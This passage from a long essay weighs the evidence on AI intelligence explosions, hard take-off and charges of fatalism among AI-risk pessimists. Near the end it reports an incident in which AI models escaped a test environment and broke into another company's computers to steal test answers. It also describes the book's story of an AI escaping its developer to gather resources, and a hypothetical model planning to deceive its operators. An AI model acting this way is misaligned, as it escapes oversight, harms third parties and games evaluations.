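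An explosion in Tadepalli's sense would not have to be quick, because he counts any acceleration that sustains itself while computing power and human labour stay fixed. At his central value of 1.07, the ten doublings in the worked example would take about 49 months instead of 60.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which Harris has summarised, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or a few years. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary support, and gives several reasons to doubt it. He thinks people should consider an explosion unlikely until there is much better evidence.

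One is that the easy discoveries come first. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put vastly more money and labour into research, and by one estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this evidence against Bostrom, who argued that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months. If effort had been constant, a more intelligent designer would obviously have made faster progress.

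Another argument is that more computing power has produced surprisingly little additional intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became about 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in hardware has produced only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, whose small advantage over the average person as a designer made the difference between inventing the computer and inventing hardly anything of importance. Thorstad replies that the example shows at most that the claim is true at some times, while an intelligence explosion requires it to stay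 true throughout. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but did not invent the computer.

Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom and Chalmers is persuasive, but diminishing returns are less damaging to the newer models. The economists' equation already includes them in the exponent β, and r can exceed 1 even when ideas get harder to find, because the number of automated researchers also grows. One commenter on Harris's summary makes this point about economic growth models in general. Another replies that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. Thorstad asked for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh them, and estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1 do not provide one.

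Intelligence has no natural unit, so the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and any comparison with transistors depends on the scale chosen. Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on how much a better system speeds up research, which transistor counts do not measure.

Thorstad's remaining concern is bottlenecks. If AI progress needs several ingredients and one of them is hard to speed up, that one will limit the overall pace. A third commenter argues that developers can often replace one ingredient with another. If they run short of data, for instance, they can design algorithms that need less or use computing power to generate more. The main technical dispute about r is now whether developers can also find substitutes for computing power.

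### Computing power and the length of each round

AI researchers need a lot of computing power to run experiments, and if AI supplied a million new researchers tomorrow, they would have to share the existing computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training runs of its models.

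How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In their main model, labour and computing power replace each other easily, so cheap AI researchers could speed up progress without more computers. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, labour and computing power are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve little without more computing power.

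The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, more efficient software does not remove the constraint. Chan and colleagues explain that it reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, but makes the frontier models larger in the same proportion. They think it is an open question whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at a much larger scale, yet researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

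Algorithms may also need large computers before they show any benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more computers. An explosion driven by software alone would stop there. But developers may have found mainly algorithms that suit large computers because they kept getting larger computers. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds.

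The time each round of self-improvement takes is a separate limit. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the usual equations treat self-improvement as a smooth flow, but it actually happens in rounds. A system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He shows that capability can approach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes three months, capability never becomes infinite, however large the improvement in each round.

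The result is relevant to a hard take-off even though nobody in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. The economists' curves become steep because doubling times shrink without limit, but the largest training runs now take three months or more. Developers would need a way to avoid these long runs, such as repeatedly improving a single model after its main training. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far this can go.

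Ord also found that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A), capability follows a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. The usual equation, which raises A to some power, excludes this possibility. In that equation, any r above 1 means infinite capability by a fixed date, so that conclusion comes partly from the choice of formula.

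However, a hard take-off could still happen even if generations are long and doubling times never shrink to days. If each round takes three months and brings a very large improvement, the world may see a modest system one day and a vastly stronger one the next. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improvement, because society would lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate strength. Such a jump would require a much larger gain in one round than developers have achieved so far.

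In an interview with Wiblin recorded on 2 July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that an explosion is credible. He thinks a lot depends on whether AI can advance through many small tweaks, which current models may be able to find themselves, or needs rare creative ideas, which they have not yet shown they can produce. His median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress is 2038, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

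He also expects a delay after any explosion. A superintelligence trained inside a data centre might be like a brilliant new graduate, better than any other applicant for an entry-level job but too inexperienced to run Apple. Gaining that experience could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. This is a good reason to expect the economy to change more slowly than the AI does, but it is less reassuring about takeover, since a system might not need management experience to break into computers.

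### Whether the loop is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues, mostly academic economists, ask whether AI progress already shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would speed up even without growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time.

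For AI self-improvement to keep accelerating, three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1. They are the return to research, the response of research effort to better AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1. When capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of tests, its response to better algorithms is estimated at about 6.5. The response of research effort to better AI therefore has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make AI researchers about 15 per cent more productive.

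Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was doubtful that AI was making programmers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer Claude model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching that threshold over the whole period would have required a more than ninefold gain.

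Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. In a survey by METR, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 per cent per point. Research as a whole is also harder to speed up than a person's tasks, because it needs experiments too. These considerations make self-sustaining acceleration less likely during the period Cunningham and colleagues studied.

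Their result is sensitive to the inputs, however. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and if the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, but they cite an estimate of tenfold for all software improvements together. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the fourfold gain would exceed it. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

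An acceleration might also be temporary. If AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that a model depends on, the others soon limit further progress, and Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard that quickly strip the lower branches and leave the higher fruit to people. The gains might also stay narrow, with AI improving quickly in programming and mathematics, where it can check its answers automatically, and slowly elsewhere.

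Those who take an explosion seriously accept most of these points but interpret them differently. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast, which suggests that many more and much faster researchers would speed it up. This is reasonable, but losing an essential input can slow progress more than adding a lot more of it speeds progress up when other inputs stay fixed.

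In a METR forecasting study from August 2025, AI experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. Even a tripling would be far from a hard take-off. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the others, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

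### What the measurements show

The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a roughly constant pace from 2022 to 2024. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says it has risen two to three times faster since September 2024, when models that reason step by step arrived, though he notes that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller change. Epoch's article *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace increased by about 90 per cent. On either estimate, the pace rose once and then held steady, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration it would keep rising.

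METR's time horizon gives more support to continuing acceleration. It doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 onwards, and Chan and colleagues put the more recent doubling time at about three months. If that pace continued, by the middle of 2028 AI could complete research projects that take people several months.

Wiblin gives several reasons for caution. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified programming problems, the kind of work AI does best. The human completion times come from people new to the code, and someone familiar with it might need as little as a tenth of the time. A 50% success rate is also too low for unsupervised work. By METR's rule of thumb, when a model succeeds on half of the tasks of a given length, it always succeeds on a third of them, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. The best models have also reached the limit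 of what METR's tasks can measure, so the index may be least informative when an acceleration would begin.

Both measures also include the effect of rapidly growing computing power. Tadepalli attributes only about 46 per cent of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more computers, which companies cannot quickly add.

More direct evidence comes from inside the companies. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index sorts the company's model research into 378 task categories, weights them by staff time, and rates how far AI has taken over each one. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the tasks. Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the company has not published them for individual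 tasks.

The increase from 1 to 26 per cent in five months is remarkable, but it measures AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If the automated 26 per cent took no time and the rest went no faster than before, the whole job would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. AI would have to do half of the work to double the speed in this way. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps people with the remaining tasks, or smaller if the work has to wait for experiments.

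The same caution applies to the number of lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the code each engineer adds to the company's software rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code does not necessarily mean more research progress. They also report that, in a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. This is probably more significant than the amount of code, because choosing what to try next is a task that sceptics expect people to keep for longer.

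METR tested how well AI agents do research on their own, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further one per cent gain took them about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each in computing. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. This fits the orchard comparison, since people had already found most of the easy improvements. A single contest with a small model is weak evidence about research inside AI companies, where there may be more left to find.

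A steady trend does not rule out an explosion either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for AI research similar to the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is the number of people each patient infects. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements build on each other from one model to the next. AI research can pass this point before anyone notices an acceleration, just as an epidemic can be growing while there are still few cases. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more computers. To tell the difference, researchers need to measure the feedback itself.

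### Jumps in the past and the human range

A trend can also break for reasons nobody was measuring. AI Impacts searched dozens of historical trends for sudden jumps and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, that each brought more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate. The study makes such jumps look more common than they are, because AI Impacts chose many of the cases after someone had already suspected a jump.

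Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI will be such a case. Christiano expects a smooth take-off because someone will build an AI that is fairly good at improving AI before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. He thinks the many companies competing to build such systems are unlikely to overlook a large, easy gain. Yudkowsky points to human evolution. Human brains differ from those of other apes mainly in size and fairly modest design changes, yet only humans went to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, so a large improvement could go unused for a long time, whereas AI companies are trying hard to automate research.

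The evidence from 2024 to 2026 fits Christiano's view better. The companies have put great effort into AI that can do research, and the measured gains have come in many steps. But smooth progress can still have sudden effects. In late 2025, many programmers went from dismissing AI agents to relying on them within about two months, although Epoch's index shows no comparable jump. Wiblin's explanation is that the models had gradually become less likely to fail at any one step of a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. Reducing its errors tenfold, to 99.9 per cent accuracy a step, raises that to 90 per cent, which turns an unreliable assistant into a useful one. Automated research could become useful just as suddenly, even if every underlying measure rises smoothly.

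Karnofsky thinks events have disproved charts in which AI shoots through the human range. He called one of them, Bostrom's, "just falsified". AI systems have spent years in or near that range, at different levels for different tasks. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, while AI agents were still struggling to run a shop.

He is right about the chart as a description of progress so far. But the evidence does not rule out a later jump, because human researchers have done most of the work of improving AI through the range of human ability. A hard take-off would begin when AI no longer needed them, which nobody has yet observed. If the last tasks that require people also slow down all the others, automating them could suddenly speed up research a great deal after years of fairly smooth progress.

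The slow passage makes some routes to a hard take-off less likely. A single project is unlikely to surprise everyone by going from a weak system to a superintelligence when several companies already have systems that do a good part of their research. And if automation continues to spread task by task, most of the added research capacity will arrive before the last human task is automated, so that final step will add less. The risk of a sudden change is greatest if a few essential tasks remain hard to automate for a long time and are then automated together. Companies could help detect this pattern by publishing which research tasks still need people and how much time those tasks take.

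## Fatalism: what people who expect a hard take-off have written and done

People can think that humanity will very probably die and still believe that their efforts matter. A fatalist would have no reason to do research, lobby governments or write books to persuade the public, so the writings and careers of the most pessimistic people help test the charge of fatalism.

Critics tend to use "fatalism" for three different attitudes. Some people think nobody will learn to align a superintelligence in time, but that governments might still stop anyone from building one. Others think nothing anyone does will help. A third group thinks superintelligence is coming anyway, so careful people should build it first. Only the second group is fatalistic about the outcome. The third is fatalistic about superintelligence arriving but hopeful that they can shape it.

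### Yudkowsky's posts of 2022

The best evidence for the critics is an essay that Yudkowsky posted on 1 April 2022, titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even put up much of a fight. He suggested that, since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Some readers hoped he was joking because of the date, but he was joking only in the title and the answer to the last question.

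His reasons for despair had little to do with speed. He imagined a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, finding a hint that a new model was planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a system that would not plan to deceive them. They carry on because the evidence is uncertain and their rivals are close behind, and before long the warning sign disappears. This could happen as easily in a soft take-off as in a hard one. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

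In that remark he dismisses restraint by the companies as well as research, which brings him close to despairing of any action. He thought the odds of survival were so bad that doubling them would "only take them from 0% to 0%".

Yudkowsky measured dignity in log-odds of survival to give people a reason to go on. On that scale, his S-shaped logistic success curve becomes a straight line, and anyone who doubles the odds earns one unit, whatever the odds were before. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, a chance of about 0.1 per cent, one doubling raises the chance to about 0.2 per cent, which hardly seems worth the effort. Ten doublings make the odds roughly even. The tenth adds about 17 percentage points, but only because of the nine before it. Yudkowsky agreed that enough units of dignity would add up to survival, but told his readers not to get their hopes up.

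On this measure every improvement has value, which is the opposite of fatalism. But it is a poor guide to how hard people should work, because one more unit adds far more to the chance of survival when the odds are even than when they are 1 to 1,000. Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, recognised this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50 per cent likely, and that he was now trying "a little less hard" because he had become more pessimistic and had partly burned himself out.

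He wanted his readers to keep working on whatever might help in the world as it is and to tell the truth about the odds. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless battle, he replies, "Don't be ridiculous." He told readers not to panic in public or abandon ordinary ethics for a scheme that would probably fail anyway. He also warned them against betting everything on an unlikely assumption just because everyone would be dead if it were false. He thought he might be wrong in some way that made survival easier, and he wanted people to be ready to take advantage of that, which a fatalist would consider pointless.

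Many readers still heard resignation. One replied that making dignity the goal was, emotionally, "tantamount to giving up". *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, both the bleak odds and the aim of maximising log-odds, but objects that talk of dignity is depressing and demotivating. In a card game, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player, who should play as if it will come. Karnofsky was less gloomy about the odds, and in *Success without dignity* he sketched how humanity might survive without handling the problem especially well.

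In June 2022 Yudkowsky followed his April essay with *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will kill everyone. He called it a poorly organised collection of "individual rants" but published it because publishing nothing seemed slightly less dignified. Here he did argue partly from speed, citing DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also argued that people get only one try at aligning the first dangerous system.

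But he denied that alignment is impossible. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work. He would have settled for a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He despaired of learning enough in the time available, which is a reason to want more time. But in 2022 he saw no way to get it, because powerful computer chips were everywhere and researchers kept spreading the methods. He was therefore close to despairing of any action that year, although he continued to act.

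### MIRI's turn from research to policy

At the end of 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the research effort the institute had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) told its supporters that it had made public communication and policy change its new top priority, while continuing to support some technical research. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for long enough to find a realistic way forward.

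This is a clear example of despair about technical fixes, and it led to political action. That action also addresses the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2022, that if two careful companies stop, a third can carry on. An agreement between governments could bind all of them.

MIRI (2025) explained that it had changed its strategy because trends in the field were "increasingly pointing to disaster". It did more in public as its forecast got worse, which counts against the idea that pessimism must lead to inactivity.

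The new work may still be ineffective. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a representative of the institute admitted that outsiders would find its next projects hard to evaluate, because it intended to try things unlike anything it had done before. The best precedent they could offer was a book and its publicity, which had also been new to the institute.

### The case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

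Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so they have little control over what goals a system acquires. They think a superintelligence would probably acquire goals nobody intended and be powerful enough to achieve them.

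The argument does not depend on a hard take-off, since a system that takes five years to become strong enough to defeat humanity is as deadly as one that takes five days. The book illustrates the danger with a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its developer and gathers money, computers and human helpers before it becomes superintelligent.

A slower take-off weakens the book's case but does not refute it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a short version of the same case, begins with the claim that AI capable of science and engineering would probably far outperform people "immediately (or very quickly)". If AI instead stays near the human level for several years, researchers have longer to study its goals, though they still cannot safely test a correction on a system that could take over.

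They want governments to stop everyone. International monitors would oversee all the computing power that could train or run very capable AI. As a cautious limit, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 outside this system. Governments would also ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build, and would have to be willing, as a last resort, to destroy a data centre in a country that ignored the rules.

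Researchers at MIRI have since drafted an international agreement along these lines. They concede that it would sacrifice useful AI and the United States' technological lead, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider these drawbacks smaller than the danger of a race to superintelligence. People who believed that the outcome was fixed would not have bothered to weigh the plan's drawbacks.

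A ban also has to be in place before the take-off it is meant to prevent, so people who expect a hard take-off have reason to want negotiations to start early. A soft take-off would make an agreement easier to reach, because governments would have more time and probably more alarming incidents to persuade them.

### Amodei on doom and inevitability

In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged people to avoid "doomerism" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He meant the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called "false and self-fulfilling", and more generally a quasi-religious way of thinking about the risks. He thought that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that they had provoked a backlash by demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. By 2026, in his view, hopes for AI were driving many political decisions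 even though the real danger was much closer.

Amodei describes harm caused by activists asking for too much too early. This is different from the way a belief in doom could fulfil itself, by making people stop trying. Calling for extreme measures may be a mistake, but people who do so have hardly given up.

Pessimists argue that training an AI on many different tasks will inevitably teach it to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei also thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, arguments that sound clean often turn out to be wrong about real AI systems. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text, whereas the argument assumes a single narrow goal. He accepts the more moderate claim that AI systems behave in strange ways, that some of this behaviour may be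 both persistent and destructive, and that in a sufficiently capable system it could threaten humanity's existence.

MIRI's side can answer that "inevitable" misdescribes its view, which is conditional, as in the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur.

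This answer rebuts the charge of fatalism, at least against MIRI's current position, but not the technical objection. Someone can be far too confident about what a superintelligence would do and still be serious about preventing one.

Near the end of his essay, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor. He argues that if one company refuses, others will build it nearly as fast, and that if every democratic country stopped, the authoritarian ones would continue. He cannot see how anyone would persuade them to stop when AI has so much economic and military value and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

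He therefore wants democracies to deny authoritarian governments the chips and chip-making equipment they need. This would give the democracies a lead of a few years, so they could build powerful AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead. He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively. His position is a hopeful version of the belief that AI is coming anyway, so careful people should build it first. It also suits his interests as the head of an AI company.

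Amodei does not strictly predict a hard take-off, but in January 2026 he wrote that AI might be one or two years from building its own successors without human help, in a loop that was strengthening every month. A short take-off would strengthen the case for building first, since a developer with a small head start might end up with all the power. It would also make being first more dangerous, because that developer would have less time to be careful.

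If belief in doom can be self-fulfilling, so can the belief that nobody can slow AI development. Governments that think a slowdown is impossible have no reason to work out how to verify one, and without a way to verify it, a slowdown remains impossible.

### Landau-Taylor's charge that the pessimists helped to build it

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor (2025) of the consultancy Bismarck Analysis argues that the pessimists' warnings advertised the power of superintelligence and so encouraged people to create it. This is a complaint about what the pessimists did, which is very different from accusing them of fatalism.

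Landau-Taylor gives several examples. The investor Peter Thiel, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of its events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, another important donor to the cause, also invested early. Landau-Taylor says that OpenAI's founders were explicitly inspired by Yudkowsky's arguments. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, and the founders of Anthropic cited ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI to set up a rival. Between 2015 and 2022, leaders of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, invited the laboratories to recruit at its conferences.

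The examples are better evidence of a belief that AI is coming anyway than of despair. Some people who became convinced that superintelligence was possible and dangerous concluded that they should help build it. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leaders of the movement in 2013, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether raising awareness might speed up the research they feared. Both thought it quite possible, but they gave him no argument that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

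His criticism is hard to reconcile with Amodei's. If the transistor made powerful AI inevitable, the pessimists can hardly have done much to hasten it. If they did hasten it by many years, then the pace of AI depends on people's choices, and slowing it looks less hopeless than Amodei suggests. Landau-Taylor's examples show that early supporters gave the companies money, staff and ideas, but they cannot show how much later these or similar companies would have appeared without that help.

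He also disputes the sense of urgency. He sees no good argument for any particular arrival date, and he thinks American institutions are getting less competent, so a delay might leave worse institutions to handle the critical moment. He would rather improve governments, universities and companies in general. If activists convince the US government that AI is supremely powerful, he expects the government to develop it for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies for a hundred years.

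Some replies to a repost of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* correct the essay's account of what the pessimists want. One commenter pointed out that most people who talk of buying time want it for technical alignment research, which accumulates, so extra years would help even if governments got worse. Another wrote that few policy organisations are working towards a pause. Most want openness about AI development, more safety research and preparations for international agreements, which would be useful however fast AI develops. A third responded to the lack of a predicted arrival date by noting that defences against asteroids are a good idea even if nobody knows that one will hit us within the next year.

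The first of these replies persuades only people who still believe in technical research. One participant in the same discussion doubted that even a century of it would be enough, and anyone who shares that doubt has to hope for something else from the delay. Yudkowsky hopes that genetic or other enhancement will produce researchers far more intelligent than any living person. Landau-Taylor calls this plan locally valid, meaning that it would help if all its premises were true. But he thinks it would take 50 years even on very optimistic assumptions, 25 to develop the technology and 25 for the children to grow up. He considers a worldwide ban of that length, with the surveillance it would require, unrealistic and oppressive.

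Washington's record so far does not show whether his prediction about the government is right. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration spent two months in the middle of 2026 restricting new AI models and releasing them selectively. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. The government was able to hold companies back for a while, but a state that wanted the most powerful models for itself could also impose such restrictions.

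### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. They wrote that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. The letter is a useful test of whether this fear leads to fatalism, because its signatories were developing AI themselves.

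SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to the open letter on the first day. There were 1,224 the next day, when Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

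The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not call for a slowdown itself. They explained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole field together.

In January, Amodei had argued that slowing AI substantially was untenable, partly because nobody could enforce an agreement. By signing in July, he asked the government to help develop the tools for one. The two statements are consistent if he still thinks a slowdown is impossible without such tools, but he had gone from describing the obstacle to asking for help removing it.

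Some of the signatories described something close to a hard take-off. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a race towards an intelligence explosion that would be like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He concluded that since no company or country would stop by itself, people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Jason Wolfe noted that many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years, and argued that work on the means of coordination should therefore start immediately. Both called for action, whereas critics of hard take-off scenarios predict that such beliefs lead to fatalism.

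It is less clear how representative the signatories are. An analysis that Zvi cites estimated that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. These figures are rough because the employee totals came from LinkedIn. Employees who didn't sign may have felt resigned, but they may equally have been unworried, busy or afraid of annoying their managers.

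A real incident may also have influenced the signatories more than any theory about take-off. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of rapid progress. He said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. If the incident prompted the letter, the signatories were responding to a warning that a hard take-off might not provide.

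Signing a letter is also a modest form of action. The signatories asked their government to do something difficult and went on building the systems that worried them. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. The letter is evidence that the signatories don't think all action is hopeless. But it fits easily with the belief that AI is coming anyway, because they can keep building until someone gives them a way to stop together.

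An opinion piece in the Deseret News (2026) said that earlier calls to put the brakes on AI had not made "the slightest difference", but its writer hoped that people inside the companies would be listened to more. A commenter on Zvi's article doubted they would be, because employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and this letter from employees was aimed at a government that dislikes ceding decisions to international bodies. Another commenter, who sometimes talks to policymakers, thought such letters were very useful because they give politicians cover to act.

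Soares reviewed the letter clause by clause. He welcomed it as progress and praised its clear request for help, but he thought its authors were playing down the danger. He saw no use in promising better security measures, which he considers futile once self-improvement is well under way. He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research accelerated out of control. In the review he despairs of technical fixes and demands political action, as MIRI has in its strategy since 2024.

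Despair that anything can be done is easier to find among onlookers, such as Noah Smith, who joked about using the extra years to try new restaurants. One commentator whom Zvi quotes used to think much the same, and compared slowing AI down to slightly delaying a roller coaster. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks an extra six months might determine how things turn out.

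## Magical thinking: claims about all-powerful machines and single decisive remedies

The charge of magical thinking, unlike the charge of fatalism, is that people leave out a step when they claim what a machine or a remedy can do. Readers can test the charge by checking whether anyone has supplied that step.

### Thinking in place of experiment

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), he attacked a scenario from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. In it, an AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and works out protein folding in a few more. It then orders proteins from a dozen laboratories and two days later has a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly thought little would happen the day after a smarter-than-human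 AI appeared. He argued that cells age at their own pace and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. An AI could simulate a cell quickly, in his view, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells.

Protein folding has turned out to be an awkward example for him. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of many proteins within minutes or hours, but it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. An AI can answer a scientific question quickly if people have already collected the data that contain the answer, but otherwise it has to wait for experiments. MIRI's expectation that a superintelligence would need few experiments is therefore a guess about what the existing data contain as well as about what the machine could do.

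Stephen Pimentel, an engineer and essayist, makes a similar point about hardware in The Blaze's *GOD-TIER AI?*. Even if an AI designs a better chip, somebody has to make it in a factory that depends on rare minerals and global supply chains. Neither objection rules out a hard take-off in software alone. AI experiments run on computers, so they need no living cells or new factories, although they need computing power and the largest take months. Kelly and Pimentel cast more doubt on what a superintelligence could invent in its first week than on whether one could arise that quickly.

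### Persuasion and force

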